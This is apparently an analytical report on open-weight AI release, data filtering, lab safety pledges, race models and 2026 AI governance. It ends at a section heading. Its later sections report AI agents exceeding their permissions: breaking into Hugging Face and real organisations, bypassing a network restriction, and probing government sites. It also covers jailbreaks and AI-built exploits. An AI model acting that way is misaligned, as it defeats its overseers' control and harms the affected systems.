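Filtering the training data is the main remedy under study for open-weight models. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of these topics and did not lower their scores on unrelated tests.

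The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. Someone who wanted to undo the filtering would therefore need computing power and a large collection of the right texts, which a novice would struggle to assemble.

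But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt or in search results, so filtering would do less to stop a trained biologist, who knows which papers to supply. GLM-5.2 also has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on a model that size.

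Filtering training data is nearly useless against hacking, because a model can still use information supplied in the prompt. CAISI's exploit test gives the model a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. The task includes everything specific to the attack, so the model only has to reason about the code. A real attacker can often supply the same material, because software makers publish their fixes. Filtering can't remove information about unknown flaws either, because it isn't in the training data.

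### What a lead is worth

If developers cannot keep hacking skills out of open-weight models, safeguards on closed models mainly provide an adaptation buffer, which ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. After that, the leading developer's safeguards restrict access only to abilities that the open-weight model lacks. AISI describes the buffer as time for defenders to prepare, and its value depends on how much they get done before it ends.

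Suppose, as an invented example, that a closed model finds a set of flaws, that fixes are available immediately, and that every two months half of the systems still exposed install them. The share still exposed when an equally capable open-weight model appears is:

share still exposed = 0.5^(lead in months ÷ 2)

| Lead | Systems still exposed |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 71% |
| 2 months | 50% |
| 4 months | 25% |
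| 5 months | 18% |
| 7 months | 9% |
| 10 months | 3% |

A five-month lead protects most systems, but a one-month lead protects fewer than a third. Shortening the lead from ten months to four, the two ends of AISI's estimates for 2025 and 2026, leaves about eight times as many systems exposed. Z.ai's two-week delay would have given owners time to fix about 15% of the systems still exposed.

These assumptions are generous to defenders. If defenders need the first two months to find the flaws and write the fixes, only three months of a five-month lead remain for installing them, and 35% of systems are still exposed at the end. If one system in ten never gets fixed, 26% are still exposed even after five full months of installing. Some owners take years to install fixes. The agent in Operation Snowball, which ran on a DeepSeek model, used flaws catalogued in 2013 and 2020.

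The calculation also covers only the flaws that defenders have found. Anthropic's partners used their head start to find more than 10,000, but months of searching with Mythos-class models evidently left many others for a free model to find. Working later with GLM-5.3, Anthropic's researchers found previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, and the model combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers.

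Cost is unlikely to hold attackers back for long. In another of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. The work took eight hours, $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

### Why biology has no quick patch

A software maker that learns of a flaw can write a fix in days and send it to millions of machines over the internet. Protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. That was very fast for a vaccine, but most of the world's population still had to wait for a dose.

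Defenders in biology also rarely know what to prepare for. Mozilla can fix a flaw that a model finds in Firefox, but vaccine makers have no single target if a model could help design many different pathogens. General defences exist, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new diseases and stockpiling good masks, but they take years of work and public money.

If closing half of the gap in these defences took three years, a five-month lead would leave about 91% of it open, compared with 18% of systems in the software example. A buffer of a few months therefore helps a good deal in computer security but very little in biology. Filtering, by contrast, looks promising for biology and weak for security. A developer planning to publish weights could reasonably use filtering to reduce the biology risk, and delay publication to reduce the hacking risk until defenders have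 had time to use the model.

Even after the weights are published, laboratory work still delays someone who wants a biological weapon, whereas a hacker's agent can start as soon as it has a server.

### Should developers publish the weights?

Supporters of open release got their best example in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that Hugging Face defended itself with GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused to help. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stopped this attack can fend off millions more.

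Open weights also have less dramatic advantages. AISI notes that an organisation can run such a model without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to its own work. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights. The provider also cannot change or withdraw the model later, which British hospitals that lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June because of a dispute in Washington might well value.

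The last advantage also affects how power is distributed. If only closed models are good enough for serious work, a few companies and the governments with authority over them decide who may use the technology and on what terms. Open-weight models give everyone else a fallback. But an unrestricted model could also concentrate power if a small group used it to attack institutions that cannot make repairs fast enough.

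Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders. He told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with leading hacking skills. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the debate. In its analysis, Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but they accept that the model's abilities can also help defenders.

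Delangue and Papadatos disagree mainly about speed. If defenders can find and repair flaws as fast as attackers can exploit them, giving everyone the same model helps defenders at least as much as attackers. The patching figures suggest that most defenders cannot yet work that fast. Hugging Face is also an unusually skilled defender whose staff could set up a model of this size during an attack. A town hall or a small clinic could not do that, but would still face attackers who can run one.

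The Hugging Face case shows that closed developers' safeguards can fail defenders when they most need help. Publishing the weights is not the only possible remedy. A vetting programme that could approve a company under attack within the hour would have met the same need, but the vetting programmes of 2026 were designed for applications made in advance.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise: a rigorous risk assessment would determine how openly each model is released. Most models would pass easily because they cannot do anything that existing models cannot. A model with new hacking abilities would go to defenders first, and to everyone else once the most important systems had been patched. Z.ai followed roughly this order with GLM-5.3, and its two-week delay is evidence that an open-weight developer will accept some restraint voluntarily. But two weeks is very short compared with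 any of the patching figures above.

A longer delay would have a commercial cost. Open-weight developers compete partly by offering for free what closed ones charge for, and a model loses much of its appeal if a rival releases an equally good one first. Investors have shown little sign of objecting to Z.ai's approach. CAISI reports that the company's market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market debut in January to $65 billion in July, a month after it released GLM-5.2. The release was probably only one of many reasons, but Z.ai had no obvious financial reason to wait longer next time.

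## Anthropic's pause pledge (2023 to 2026): how competition changes what developers promise

Z.ai had no published safety framework, so its two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3 did not fulfil any promise. Anthropic (2023), by contrast, pledged in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to stop training more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for them. In February 2026 the company replaced that pledge with commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

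### The promise of 2023

Anthropic set out a procedure for deciding when to pause. It would test a model for dangerous abilities at least every three months, and each time the model's effective computing power, which includes gains from better training methods, had grown fourfold. The company set the tests to give a warning before a model became seriously dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the right safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it confirmed that the model was close to the next safety level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and could protect the model's weights to the standard that level required. If a model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its leaders would consider deleting them.

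The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This made the pledge more believable, because a developer that would go bankrupt during a long pause has little choice but to resume.

Anthropic could not use a rival's dangerous model to excuse breaking its pledge, because it had committed to measuring a model's risk against a world without other advanced AI systems. According to a footnote, the aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom". This baseline also avoids the weakness of judging models by marginal risk, where each dangerous release makes the next one look harmless. The policy did allow for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments, but not merely because an ordinary competitor had a better product.

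*Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. But the commitment was voluntary, and Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies.

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. Critics of the Claude Opus 4 launch faulted the company for this two months later. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force at that launch, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically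 dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company now promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, so it could use temporary measures instead of pausing.

### Why Anthropic changed it

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

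The announcement gives three further reasons. The first is that capability thresholds turned out to be hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were also ambiguous (Anthropic, 2026). Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The company could apply safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade governments and rivals to do the same.

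Anthropic also blamed the political climate. It had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly and put competitiveness and growth first. Its remaining reason was that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for future models. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

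Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them. It rejected this option because it would have defeated the policy's purpose. Outsiders would have found loosened definitions harder to notice than a changed pledge, so the company deserves some credit for making the change openly.

The argument about rivals is harder to accept in full. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and had considered them when it wrote the footnote. Any developer that believes it is more responsible than the others can also make this argument, and that probably includes most of them. If each one continues because it does not trust the rest, nobody pauses, even if all of them would prefer to.

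### What remains of the pledge

Anthropic now commits itself differently in three situations.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
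| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has no commitment to delay if it lacks a clear lead and at least one comparable competitor is careless. The situation in 2026 was close to this. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI released a model in the same range, and FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok.

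The commitments to delay are also limited to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.0 sets that threshold at the ability to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. A model that could help people make biological weapons but could not speed up research this much would not trigger either commitment, however far ahead Anthropic was.

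In the policy, Anthropic still promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as the original Constitutional Classifiers. For models that could help experts make new and far worse weapons, it promised protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause but kept its specific promise to run the safeguards it already had, which it could do because they were working and had become inexpensive to run.

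For those more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect weights even against well-resourced attackers, but its own plan does not promise that level of security. Competition has therefore had much more effect on Anthropic's promises about safeguards it had yet to build than on its promises about existing ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no separate threshold for hacking, so no specific rule required the company to withhold Claude Mythos Preview six weeks later because of its hacking abilities. In April the company added a clarification that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Version 3.4, from July, goes slightly further, saying the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations the policy does not list. This gives some indication of Anthropic's intentions, but nobody could show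 that the company had broken such a promise.

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise of more openness. It must publish a roadmap of safety goals, grade its own progress, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. These measures can reveal that a safeguard is missing, but they do not oblige the company to wait until it has one.

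### Did Anthropic break its word?

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the change the policy's most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that developers' safety promises are worthless, and many now expect Anthropic to make some effort but do little that would interfere with its business. Critics also ask why other developers should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

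Someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change defended it in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The writer argues that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the writer accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself so that it could not give in to temptation later, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

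A reader replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong says that Anthropic's staff gave the impression that the policy was binding. According to this reader, employees said more than a dozen times that the policy would prevent the company from backing out later. In nearly every conversation, they called it an explicit commitment for which people should hold Anthropic accountable.

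The written policies only partly support the defence. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the 2023 version described loosening restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and its footnote about rivals is evidence against the defence. Someone who joined or supported Anthropic in 2023 could reasonably have expected it to pause even if its competitors did not.

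Anthropic changed the rule beforehand, as its procedures allowed, rather than training a model in open breach of the pledge and rewriting the rule afterward. But people make binding promises for the times when keeping them will be hard. If a company can withdraw a promise as soon as such a time looks likely, outsiders learn little from the promise about what the company will do then.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

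In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

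The condition about overall risk may be easy to meet, because a second dangerous model adds little risk. It therefore protects least when another developer has already released a dangerous model. The duty to acknowledge the change is more useful, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met it. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

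Google DeepMind expressed a similar reservation in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It wrote that some safeguards would benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did. In a later update, Google DeepMind (2025) stated that it continued to apply safeguards before a model reached a specific threshold, as part of normal development.

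OpenAI's requirements apply by default, but the company can loosen them if a rival is careless. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. As written, OpenAI's arrangement is better for the public, because the company has to justify departing from its rule. But each company can most easily invoke its clause about competitors when a careless rival has a strong model, which is also when the public most needs another developer to be careful.

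### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out why developers might behave this way long before any of these policies existed. They imagined several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

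score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. These probabilities depend only on the winner's safety, because no other team finishes.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can overtake most rivals by cutting corners when µ is small.

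Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *d*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *d* × *s* × *e*/µ.
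- It would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and its project is now riskier by *d* when it does, so it loses *d*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. According to the formula, teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, dislike each other more, or gain more from cutting corners.

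The paper also gives formulas for races in which each team knows only its own capability, and in which everyone knows everyone's. With µ = 1, so that dropping every precaution is worth as much as the largest possible difference in skill, the chance of a disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
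| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, and halving the enmity lowers it. More teams can occasionally make the race safer, because if each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. This effect matters only when skill counts for much more than it does in the table.

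The effect of information is less intuitive. A team that knows nothing chooses a moderate level of safety because it might be strong or weak. A team that knows it is weak has to take large risks to have a chance. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from a close second. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its safety below *s* − *g*, so its project would be worth less than that to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as:

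*s* ≤ *g* / *e*

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still discourages the runner-up, so it can be careful only if its lead is large. Anthropic's 2026 policy has much the same logic, since the company's commitment to delay when it is ahead lasts only while it believes its lead is significant.

### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues suggest refining their model by letting teams have uncertain knowledge of each other, dislike some rivals more than others, or react to each other over time instead of settling at once on an equilibrium. Readers discussing the paper in *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator, and one pointed out that a team may need some safety to build anything that works in the real world. Safeguards can also become cheaper, as Anthropic's biology classifiers did, and a developer then gains much less by leaving them out.

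The model also has a single finish line. Real developers release a new AI model every few months, so each can see how the others behaved last time and respond. A company that launches carelessly may lose customers or have to withdraw its product.

Misuse makes the situation worse than in the race model, because developers who lose the race also sell their AI models, and attackers can use those instead. In the race model, the losers never finish, so a careful winner makes everyone safe.

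The finding about information concerns what teams know about each other's capability, so it does not show that keeping safeguards secret would help. Anthropic has promised to match careful competitors, which it can do only if it can see how careful they are.

### Two firms deciding whether to wait

A smaller game shows when a promise to wait can work. In this invented example, two firms have equally good models whose safeguards are not ready, and each must decide whether to delay or ship. If both delay, each earns 8. If both ship, each earns 5, because they share the market and the resulting harm damages both. If only one ships, it earns 10 and the other earns 3.

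The table gives one firm's earnings from delaying and from shipping under three sets of rules.

| Rules | If the rival delays | If the rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | Delay 8, ship 10 | Delay 3, ship 5 |
| Penalty of 3 for shipping | Delay 8, ship 7 | Delay 3, ship 2 |
| Shipping alone is worth only 7 | Delay 8, ship 7 | Delay 3, ship 5 |

In the basic game, a firm earns 2 more by shipping, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore ship and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had waited. A promise to wait by only one firm does not help, because if it keeps the promise, its rival ships and earns 10 while the firm that waited earns 3, which is the outcome Anthropic feared.

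A penalty of 3 makes delaying the better choice whatever the rival does, and any penalty above 2 would be enough. It has to apply to both firms, because if only one faces it, that firm delays and earns 3 while the other ships and earns 10.

Now remove the penalty, but suppose that shipping alone is worth only 7, because the government may force a bad launch off the market, as it did with Claude Fable 5. A firm should then do whatever its rival does. If both delay, neither gains by shipping, and if both ship, neither gains by delaying. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on trust. If *p* is the chance that the rival delays, a firm expects to earn:

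delay: 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 5*p*

ship: 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 2*p*

A firm does better by waiting when *p*, the probability that the other firm will wait, is above two thirds. A believable promise to wait is valuable because a rival that is sure the other firm will wait earns more by waiting too. If the firm can withdraw its promise, *p* may fall below two thirds, and both firms may ship even though neither wanted to.

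The more competitors a firm has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will delay. Suppose a firm has four rivals, each 90% likely to delay, and just one rival shipping would spoil the market for those that wait. The chance that all four delay is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below the two thirds needed. The firm therefore ships, even though it expects each rival to delay. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has the same difficulty, because it requires strong evidence about all of them.

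The earnings in the example include harm to the public only when it costs the firms money, such as through lawsuits or lost customers. If most of the harm falls on other people, waiting can be the right choice for society even when it is a poor choice for both firms.

### Evidence that competition weakens safeguards

In April 2025, Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. He was responding to recent press reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. His reply is plausible for tests that a computer can run and score, but less convincing for expert red-teaming, where testers need time to learn from each attempt. The reports are consistent with commercial pressure, but shorter reviews alone do not show that the tests got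 worse or that competition was the reason.

The policies are better evidence because anyone can compare the old and new versions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold, and that some had made these pledges depend on what competitors did. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and asked Anthropic to restore its old commitment. Anthropic itself cited competition as a reason for the change.

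A panel of seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Eight of these companies had also been graded the previous winter. Four of their grades had since fallen, three were unchanged, and only Meta's had risen. These changes are weak evidence of a general decline in safeguards, because the grades also cover many other matters, such as military work, whistleblowing and privacy. The institute also campaigns on AI policy, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence from October 2025. A company that disagreed with the statement could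 lose marks without having weaker safeguards.

The race model predicts that when each team knows its own capability, the weaker ones take fewer precautions. Developers behind the leaders did generally get lower grades, which fits this prediction. But the leaders can also afford larger safety teams and attract more scrutiny, so the pattern would probably appear even without a race.

Experts expect competition to cause harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, averaged 3.49, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. The experts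 estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as before.

With practical countermeasures, the specialists' estimate for competition fell to 10% or less, while those for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10%. They seem to have thought that governments and companies could do something about the race. Saeri and colleagues caution that these are beliefs, not measured frequencies. The survey shows that many specialists share the worry, but it is not separate evidence that competition has already weakened any particular safeguard.

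### The delays of 2026

Competition does not always override caution, as OpenAI held back several times in 2026. Besides the two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI stopped another training run after an agent got around a network restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. The accounts differ on which incident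 mattered most, but both describe agents acting without permission.

Later that month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, because OpenAI had a model ready to sell and faced strong competitors but still decided not to release it.

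Anthropic also paused some work, even though it had given up its general pledge to do so six months earlier. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported halting outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

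All these pauses, and the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, followed problems with the models' own behavior. These cases show that developers will sometimes accept a delay, but not that the safeguards against human misuse were strong, because a model that follows its instructions perfectly could still help a criminal who wrote them.

Developers also have more reason to prevent a model from misbehaving than to prevent people from misusing it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, everyone could see whose agents they were. A model that exceeds its permissions is also a poor product for business customers. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, however, investigators may never learn which model it was, and the developer can blame the attacker. Competition can therefore allow developers to be cautious about agents while discouraging stricter misuse safeguards that annoy paying customers.

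The delay to the Astra line was also fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after its predecessor was due. The new model was less resistant to jailbreaks in early tests, so the extra time had not strengthened every safeguard against misuse.

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute points out that each would do so only if other well-funded developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time and under terms everyone could verify. None had specified what would start or end such a pause, or who would decide.

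## The White House accord and the first binding laws (2026): one standard for all rivals

The leading developers had said they could slow down only if their rivals did too, and a common standard could give them that assurance. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed one at the White House, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term President Trump wants officials to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

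### What the six companies signed

The accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

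Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. None of the four layers specifies how hard a model must be to jailbreak, so two companies could both pass with safeguards of very different strength. Each company also has a reason to pick an auditor who is easy to satisfy.

A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes an entirely voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight. In the two-firm game above, both firms waited once each stood to lose enough by shipping early. The accord's only comparable deterrent is embarrassment, although the signatories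 accepted that its measures might later become law.

White House officials met the signatories on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will also "aim to" hold the first meeting of its board committee by 31 January. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder for them to learn whether the auditor found any problems.

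OpenAI acted early, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said this met its commitments under the accord. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

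These first assessments cover whether models behave as intended during training and internal use. The White House's December milestones also emphasize models that enter systems unexpectedly. Both matter, but neither would show the public how well a released model resists a customer who wants help with an attack. Even good auditors may struggle because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

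Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and leaders from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. It matters more for misuse that the open-weight developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral aren't signatories. xAI's signature is useful because Grok did worst in FAR.AI's tests, but even if Grok improves, an attacker can still download Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

### Testing before release

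On 2 June, almost four months before the accord, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their models, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. The order gives officials a chance to test models before public release, while the accord mostly concerns how companies check themselves.

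The testing framework under the order is also voluntary, and in September it was still secret. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. A company that cannot see what its rivals must pass has little reason to trust that they face the same standard. Some secrecy is justified, because a published test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. The government could still publish the required level of protection and keep the individual questions secret.

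Refusing to cooperate may also be riskier than the word "voluntary" suggests. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, American developers already face a penalty for a launch that officials dislike, but they can't look up in advance what would trigger the penalty.

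### Proposals to slow down together

In July, the public letter *Pacing the Frontier* raised the idea of slowing AI progress. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. He asked for outside evaluators inside companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation.

Amodei published a more detailed proposal for legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main parts:

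- Developers would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
- Evaluators would work inside companies with access like that of employees.
- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

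The waiting period would slow AI-driven research but would not by itself keep a model from customers. Testing backed by the power to block releases would do more to prevent misuse. Amodei also said that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

The most common objection is that China would catch up. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most advanced AI first. The concern is serious, because GLM-5.3 followed Claude Mythos Preview by less than five months. A delay of 60 to 90 days would use up about 40 to 60% of a five-month lead if Chinese developers kept working at the same speed.

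But a minimum standard for safeguards need not take nearly that long to meet. Biology classifiers have become cheap to run, and a developer can build them while it trains its next model. The fear of losing ground to China is therefore a much better argument against a long pause than against a rule requiring every hosted model to resist known jailbreaks. Adequate protection against hacking would probably take longer to develop.

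Another worry is that the leading companies want rules that only they can afford. Dean Ball voiced a similar suspicion about Fable 5 in June. Anthropic's own legislative framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These thresholds protect start-ups from the cost of compliance, but they also exempt any small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply or gets one by distilling a rival's.

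Some lawmakers think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. The ban would address a different danger from most of the misuse described above.

### Could rivals legally agree to wait?

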